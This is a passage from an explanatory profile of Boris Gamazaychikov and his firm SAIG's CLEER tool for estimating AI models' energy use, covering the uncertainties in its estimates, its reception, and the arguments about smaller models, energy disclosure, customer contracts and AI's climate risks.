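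*The Real Cost of Context* (2026) describes a similar method, which matches a closed service's response times to those of models on local machines. It states that the estimate depends on the power characteristics of the local set-up chosen as the match. *This Is Taking Too Long* (2026) criticises an earlier time-based method for closed models because it lacked measurements. CLEER has thousands of measurements, but all are of open models, so applying them to closed models still requires inference.

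The choice of chip adds to the uncertainty. SAIG uses GPU measurements for the models of companies other than Google. But *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have become customers for Google's TPUs. If either company answers requests on TPUs, GPU measurements may not represent that part of its service well.

Researchers can get an idea of an estimation tool's likely errors by applying it to open models, whose energy use they can measure. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, tested EcoLogits this way. EcoLogits estimates energy from a model's size and the length of its answers. Across 31 runs, the median ratio of measured to estimated energy was 0.9, close to an exact match, but individual runs ranged from 0.3 to 9.1. Part of the error came from hardware that differed from what EcoLogits assumes.

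CLEER uses a different method and may be more accurate, but errors of that size would matter more for some of its findings than for others. A ninefold error in one estimate would not erase a 30-fold gap between two models, but it could erase a fourfold gap. An average over several pairs of models is more reliable, as long as the errors aren't all in the same direction.

The findings on price and release date are more sensitive to errors in the estimates. Even if price tracked energy perfectly, random errors would make some cheaper models appear to use more energy than expensive ones. Such errors could also hide a real trend towards efficiency. The true share could therefore be lower than the estimated one in five.

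Other evidence suggests that ordinary chat is easier to estimate than heavier use. Five independent estimates for commercial chat services in Bahi's database agree within a factor of 1.8. Estimates for reasoning answers range from 1.1 to 34 Wh, a spread about as wide as the largest gap SAIG found between models.

AI companies could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing the energy each model uses per token, along with the PUE and location of the data centres that run it. SAIG designed CLEER so that a trustworthy measurement from a provider can replace the corresponding estimate without customers having to change their accounting system. SAIG has calibrated its estimates against the few figures that providers have published, so agreement with those figures is not an independent test of the method.

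### Use and reception

SAIG developed CLEER with several companies that were trying to account for their own AI use, including the online marketplace Etsy, the investment firm Hg and the tax-software company Sovos. The pilots dealt with practical questions, such as which usage records a company has and what to do when it doesn't know which provider ran a model. Trellis named Etsy as the first corporate user.

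The dashboard is free, and others may reuse its figures for non-commercial purposes with attribution. Companies that want per-token energy factors for each model must contact SAIG, which also offers a paid feed for carbon accounting software such as Watershed's. SAIG therefore has a commercial interest in having its method accepted, which makes outside checks more important.

Few such checks had appeared by early December 2026. In an October article, Saporiti reused the data, stressed that they are estimates, not measurements, and noted that GPT-6 and Gemini 4 Argon, then among the newest models, were missing. Bahi began collecting sources for the energy database almost a month after CLEER came out, but CLEER was not among the 13 sources that supplied estimates. Bahi describes the database as a selection of widely cited work, so leaving CLEER out is not a judgement on the method.

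On the day of the launch, Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reported that no AI company had published a comparison of its own models' energy use. Gamazaychikov told Heatmap News that if model makers thought the estimates were badly wrong, SAIG hoped they would "prove it with some actual data". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not seem to have responded publicly.

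## Gamazaychikov's public arguments and the objections to them

In interviews, talks and papers since 2024, Gamazaychikov has repeatedly invited AI companies to publish their own data. Gamazaychikov also argues that companies should use smaller models where these are good enough, that business customers can change the industry through their contracts, and that AI's present course is a risk to the businesses that rely on it. All four arguments go back in some form to the Salesforce years, but Gamazaychikov became more critical in tone after leaving the company.

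Most of these statements appeared in the business and climate press or on podcasts. In 2025 an OECD forum and the AI-Pulse conference also listed Gamazaychikov as a speaker. Their speaker biographies mention *The Independent*'s Climate 100 and Business Insider's AI Trailblazers. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, so these are only second-hand evidence of the honours. The latest dated statement seems to be the one to Heatmap News on 29 September 2026, with none from October to early December.

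### Smaller models

In an interview that Salesforce (2024) published on 24 July, Gamazaychikov compared using the largest model for a routine business task to taking a semi-truck to buy groceries. Gamazaychikov told Latitude Media, probably in the same year, that the industry was moving towards "orchestration", in which one model passes each request to one of several small models built for particular jobs. In Techopedia's *Exclusive Interview with Salesforce*, Gamazaychikov added that smaller models also cost less and respond faster, so choosing the greener model often saves money.

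The AI Energy Score and CLEER both support the claim that smaller models generally use less energy. The evidence that smaller models are good enough is more anecdotal. In *DeepDive*, a podcast episode recorded in February 2025 (Byford, Smith and colleagues, 2025), Gamazaychikov repeated a researcher's report that a model with a thousand parameters had outperformed one with a trillion, but he could not remember the task.

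If small models are cheaper, businesses already have a reason to choose them, yet many still pay for large ones. Buyers choose mainly on capability and price, and electricity is a small part of the price. A coding-agent task that uses 150 Wh, the reference value in Bahi's database, uses about two cents of electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. A minute of a programmer's time at $60 an hour costs a dollar, so a company will use the larger model if it saves that minute. Hemmadi reports that some businesses even encourage staff to use as much AI as possible, a practice called "tokenmaxxing".

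The argument for small models is strongest for simple tasks that a company repeats many times. Luccioni's example is a brand that wants to know whether the comments on its website are favourable. The argument is weaker for open-ended work such as programming, where a small model's failed attempts also use energy. SAIG plans tools that would automatically send each request to a suitable model, so employees wouldn't have to weigh energy against quality.

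Even a successful switch to smaller models may not reduce total energy use. When efficiency makes something cheaper, people may use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. If the energy per request halves and the number of requests triples, the total rises by half. Gamazaychikov told Techopedia that GPUs had become 36 times as efficient in seven years. Yet data centres' electricity use grew four times as fast as overall electricity use from 2017 to 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026). Greater efficiency didn't prevent this growth, though it may not have caused it, since demand for AI might have risen anyway.

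SAIG's ratios show how easily a saving could disappear. Suppose a company moves 100 chat sessions from a top model to a light one, which cuts their energy use to a quarter. If about 12 of those sessions then become typical agentic sessions, each using 27 times as much energy as a chat on the light model, the company uses about as much energy as it did before the switch. Gamazaychikov does not seem to have answered this objection publicly. Luccioni has acknowledged that efficiency alone may not be enough while demand keeps rising, as Goldman (2026) reports in *The AI boom sidelined sustainability. Two researchers want to change that*.

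Luccioni also recommends running some models on local computers, according to Trellis. This can increase energy use, because a desktop computer serves one person at a time. Adolf calculates that a model with 27 billion parameters uses up to 15 joules per token on a Mac Studio with Apple's M5 Ultra chip. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take about 2 Wh, six times OpenAI's average for a ChatGPT query. Compressing the model could reduce this by a factor of three or four, but it would still exceed the ChatGPT average.

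### Publishing energy data

Gamazaychikov makes his fullest case for disclosure in a June 2025 paper. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov et al., 2025) argues that AI developers have become less open about environmental impact and that unreliable estimates have filled the gap. Gamazaychikov, then still at Salesforce, analysed disclosure, and Theo Alves da Costa of the consultancy Ekimetrics analysed the news coverage. The fourth author is Emma Strubell.

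Gamazaychikov took 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025 from a dataset by the research group Epoch AI and sorted them into three groups. For models with "direct disclosure", the developer had reported energy use or emissions. For those with "indirect disclosure", the developer had published the weights or the amount of computing used in training, so outsiders could estimate energy use or emissions. The rest had "no disclosure".

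From 2010 to 2018, no developer disclosed anything directly, and 17 percent of models had indirect disclosure. Direct disclosure peaked at 10 percent in 2022, then fell sharply as companies released more closed commercial models. By the first quarter of 2025, most of the notable models again had no disclosure.

The paper is also the source of the Carbon Trust's statement that 84 percent of AI use was of models without disclosure. That figure is a share of the tokens that went through OpenRouter in May 2025. Of OpenRouter's 20 most-used models, only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had direct disclosure, and three others had indirect disclosure. OpenRouter's traffic leaves out people who use ChatGPT in OpenAI's own app, so the share of all AI use without disclosure was probably higher.

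Alves da Costa examined 100 articles that came up in Google News for "ChatGPT energy consumption". Of these, 53 reported that a ChatGPT request uses 3 Wh or ten times as much energy as a Google search, and only five explicitly called for caution or transparency. Articles found with a single search phrase aren't a representative sample of journalism, but they show what a reader looking up the topic would have found.

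Luccioni and colleagues trace the 3 Wh figure to two unrelated statements. In 2023 John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told Reuters that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. An estimate published that October combined this with Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 Wh for an average search. Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI, and the Reuters article was about the financial cost of AI search. BetaKit was still repeating the comparison in May 2026, in its article on the launch of Luccioni and Gamazaychikov's own firm.

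Another popular claim, that training an AI model emits as much carbon as five cars in their lifetimes, comes from Strubell's 2019 study. The claim overstates the emissions of most training runs and greatly understates those of the largest. The five-car figure, 284 tonnes, was for an automated search for the best model design, which developers rarely run. The same study included training runs that emitted as little as 12 kilograms. But Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family, 40 times the five-car figure.

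Better figures for single requests appeared in the summer of 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh, and Google reported 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt in its Gemini apps. Epoch AI independently estimated about 0.3 Wh for OpenAI's GPT-4o. By these figures, 3 Wh was roughly ten times too high.

The published figures also support an objection to worrying about AI's energy use at all. Someone who asks ChatGPT 20 questions a day uses about 2.5 kilowatt-hours a year, less than a thousandth of what a German household uses. But these figures describe ordinary chat in 2025, and the use of agents has grown since. A programmer who gives an agent five 150 Wh tasks on each of 250 working days would use about 190 kilowatt-hours a year, about 75 times as much as the ChatGPT user.

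The companies' figures also cover only the use of models, not their development, where disclosure is still poor. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that ten companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, disclosed none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their models.

Companies often cite competition to justify this secrecy. Luccioni and colleagues answer that food makers compete even though they must list their ingredients. The comparison is imperfect, because an ingredients list leaves out the recipe, whereas a rival could use energy per token and the speed of a service to estimate a model's size and running costs. A company could still publish a range or a rating, which would reveal less.

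Luccioni and colleagues want governments to require detailed reports from AI companies, and suggest making access to public markets and funding conditional on those reports. Gamazaychikov had taken a milder position in February 2025, calling for "smart regulation" that would not slow innovation. *The environmental impacts of AI*, a policy primer from September 2026, describes highly ambitious international regulation as unrealistic at present and recommends labels and voluntary coalitions. If that is right, much of the pressure on AI companies will have to come from their customers.

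### Tenders and contracts

In 2024 Gamazaychikov advised companies to ask their AI suppliers about efficiency. By the launch of SAIG in May 2026, he had expanded this advice into a plan for changing the industry. He told Latitude Media that business customers can't choose the GPU or data centre that runs a model, but that their spending will ultimately have to justify the trillions of dollars going into AI infrastructure. He argued that they should therefore put environmental criteria into tenders and contracts, and ask suppliers what they measure, where their models train and run, and what energy and infrastructure those models rely on.

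Gamazaychikov singled out data centres that generate their own power off the grid, especially from gas. He argued that contracts should require suppliers to disclose these sites, even if the operator plans to connect them to the grid later. He expects them to be a small part of the market in the long run but particularly risky for customers. SAIG's default carbon intensity for on-site gas is almost twice the average for the American grid.

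The precedent is corporate climate targets. Large companies that had set targets for their own emissions asked their suppliers to do the same, and Gamazaychikov says this led thousands of companies to set targets and helped the market for renewable energy grow. Companies that buy AI inside other software could apply the same kind of pressure indirectly. Gamazaychikov told Trellis that their questions together push software providers to demand answers from the AI companies.

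A maker of packaging, however, has many competitors and can't easily risk losing a large customer, whereas a handful of companies sell the most capable AI models and demand for them is strong. Gamazaychikov told Hemmadi that "very few" firms are driving the expansion of AI, which makes it easier for each of them to refuse a customer's terms. The precedent is also weaker now because, by Gamazaychikov's own account, many corporate sustainability programmes peaked in the early 2020s, before generative AI "took the air out of the room".

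Higher energy prices are unlikely to make data centre owners use less energy. Gamazaychikov and Luccioni discussed the economics on a 2026 episode of the podcast Green IO. According to the episode's summary, a one-gigawatt data centre in Texas can earn $4.5 million to $50 million for every $80,000 it spends on energy. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, $80,000 pays for one hour at full power, so the upper figure implies more than $400 billion a year from one site, which is hard to believe. Even at the lower figure, energy costs less than 2 percent of revenue, so a doubling of electricity prices would hardly affect the owner.

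The same arithmetic suggests that AI companies could afford cleaner power if the alternative were losing customers. Luccioni also regards customer demand as perhaps the strongest lever, but told Goldman that the market doesn't yet distinguish between green AI and the rest. Gamazaychikov acknowledges that customers largely aren't making these demands yet. A few large contracts won or lost over a supplier's energy data would support the argument much better than the comparison with climate targets does, but no such case seems to be public.

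### AI's course as a business risk

Gamazaychikov used the strongest language at the launch, telling Hemmadi that the "AI industry is obviously on an unsustainable trajectory" and pointing to proposed American data centres that had stalled because of local opposition from supporters of both parties. In the BetaKit interview, Gamazaychikov called AI's present structure incompatible with sustainability and said this "presents a lot of business risks".

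Gamazaychikov made a narrower version of the argument in February 2025, warning that companies increasingly had to disclose their carbon footprints and comparing buying AI without energy data to buying a fleet vehicle without knowing how much fuel it uses. The risk then was that a company couldn't account for its own emissions. By 2026 the risks Gamazaychikov described also included opposition to data centres and the reactions of staff. Gamazaychikov told Latitude Media that at several companies outside the technology industry, AI was among the first sustainability topics employees had raised at staff meetings.

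A product can be bad for the climate without being a risk to the companies that buy it. If local opposition stops a data centre, the developer bears most of the loss, and a customer can often switch to another supplier. Many companies have weakened their climate commitments as the politics changed, particularly in the United States, so missing a target may harm them less than it once did. Executives also see a risk in using too little AI, and Gamazaychikov acknowledges that investors are pressing companies to adopt it.

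One reply is that if enough data centres stall, computing becomes scarcer and more expensive for customers of every supplier. Another is that governments may intervene. At the COP31 climate conference in November 2026, the UN climate chief Simon Stiell warned that AI companies' "licence to operate is already on thin ice" and that regulation could follow, according to BusinessGreen's *COP31* (2026). Stiell cannot regulate the companies himself, so his warning shows political pressure more than an imminent rule. The risk is clearest for a company that has published an emissions target, because its growing use of AI counts towards its own total.

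### AI as a help to the climate

While at Salesforce, Gamazaychikov often paired warnings about AI's energy use with hopes for what AI could do for the environment. In the February 2025 podcast, Gamazaychikov called its promise "vast", giving examples such as speeding up science and finding substitutes for scarce materials, and said that AI "can be sustainable". But in the earlier Latitude Media interview, Gamazaychikov had said that long-term benefits would not make up for keeping coal plants open now, because a ton of carbon saved today is worth more than one saved in 20 years.

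Other guests on the podcast disagreed. Hannah Smith of the Green Web Foundation said there was no evidence that AI would solve the climate crisis, and that the main obstacles were people and politics. Will Alpine, a former Microsoft product manager who campaigns against the use of AI in oil and gas production, distinguished between analytical AI, which uses little energy and can help balance a power grid, and generative AI, which uses far more energy and whose benefits are speculative. Gamazaychikov partly agreed, saying that the models best suited to environmental problems are often not the ones that use the most energy.

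Joshi's February 2026 review supports Alpine's distinction. Joshi collected prominent claims about AI's climate benefits and found that most concerned traditional AI. Of the claims, 26 percent cited published academic research and 36 percent cited no evidence. Joshi found no example of a consumer generative system, such as ChatGPT, leading to a substantial and verifiable cut in emissions.

The review's executive summary does not name Salesforce, so these percentages should not be applied to the company, but the distinction still helps in judging its claims. Salesforce's system for forecasting customer traffic, for example, does a narrow prediction task of the traditional kind. The company has also promoted its Agentforce agents as a way to help fight climate change, citing two organisations, Good360 and Rare, that use agents to answer questions around the clock and track carbon footprints.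 Both uses may be worthwhile, but neither reduces emissions by itself.

In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni and colleagues criticise Boston Consulting Group's widely repeated estimate that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10 percent. They object that it scales up from individual projects without showing the calculation, and say that anyone who claims avoided emissions has to establish what would have happened otherwise.

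One of Gamazaychikov's own earlier claims fails this test. Gamazaychikov told Latitude Media that developers had built 13,000 models on Meta's open Llama 2, and that training them all from scratch would have emitted more than 5 million tons of carbon dioxide. That is about 385 tons per model, eight times the total emissions from the initial training of Salesforce's own models. Few of those developers would have trained a model on that scale, so building on Llama 2 probably saved much less.

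In the May 2026 interviews about SAIG, Gamazaychikov talked about risk, transparency and customers' power rather than AI as a climate solution. This is more a change of emphasis than a reversal, since AI can be on an unsustainable course that could still be changed for a better one.

### Commercial interests

Both employers stood to gain from the arguments Gamazaychikov made. Salesforce built small models for business tasks, and these look better when buyers care about energy. It had also invested in Hugging Face, its partner on the AI Energy Score, as Gamazaychikov told Techopedia. But the company also had reason to want customers to use more AI. Goldman (2024) reported in *Marc Benioff has declared a 'hard pivot' to autonomous AI agents* that Salesforce's chief executive had decided to concentrate on agents, which SAIG later found to use far more energy than chat.

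SAIG, which calls for more efficient AI, has no model to sell, but it sells advice on the risks its founders describe. Gamazaychikov told BetaKit that buyers need a "trusted, independent, third party". The firm is independent of the AI companies, but it has an interest in persuading customers that AI's energy use is a serious problem and that they can influence it.

These interests are a reason to check the arguments but not to dismiss them, and Gamazaychikov did not always take Salesforce's side. *Misinformation by Omission* criticises accounting rules that let companies use renewable energy certificates to report much lower emissions than their electricity use causes, and calls for figures based on the local grid instead. Salesforce relied partly on such certificates.
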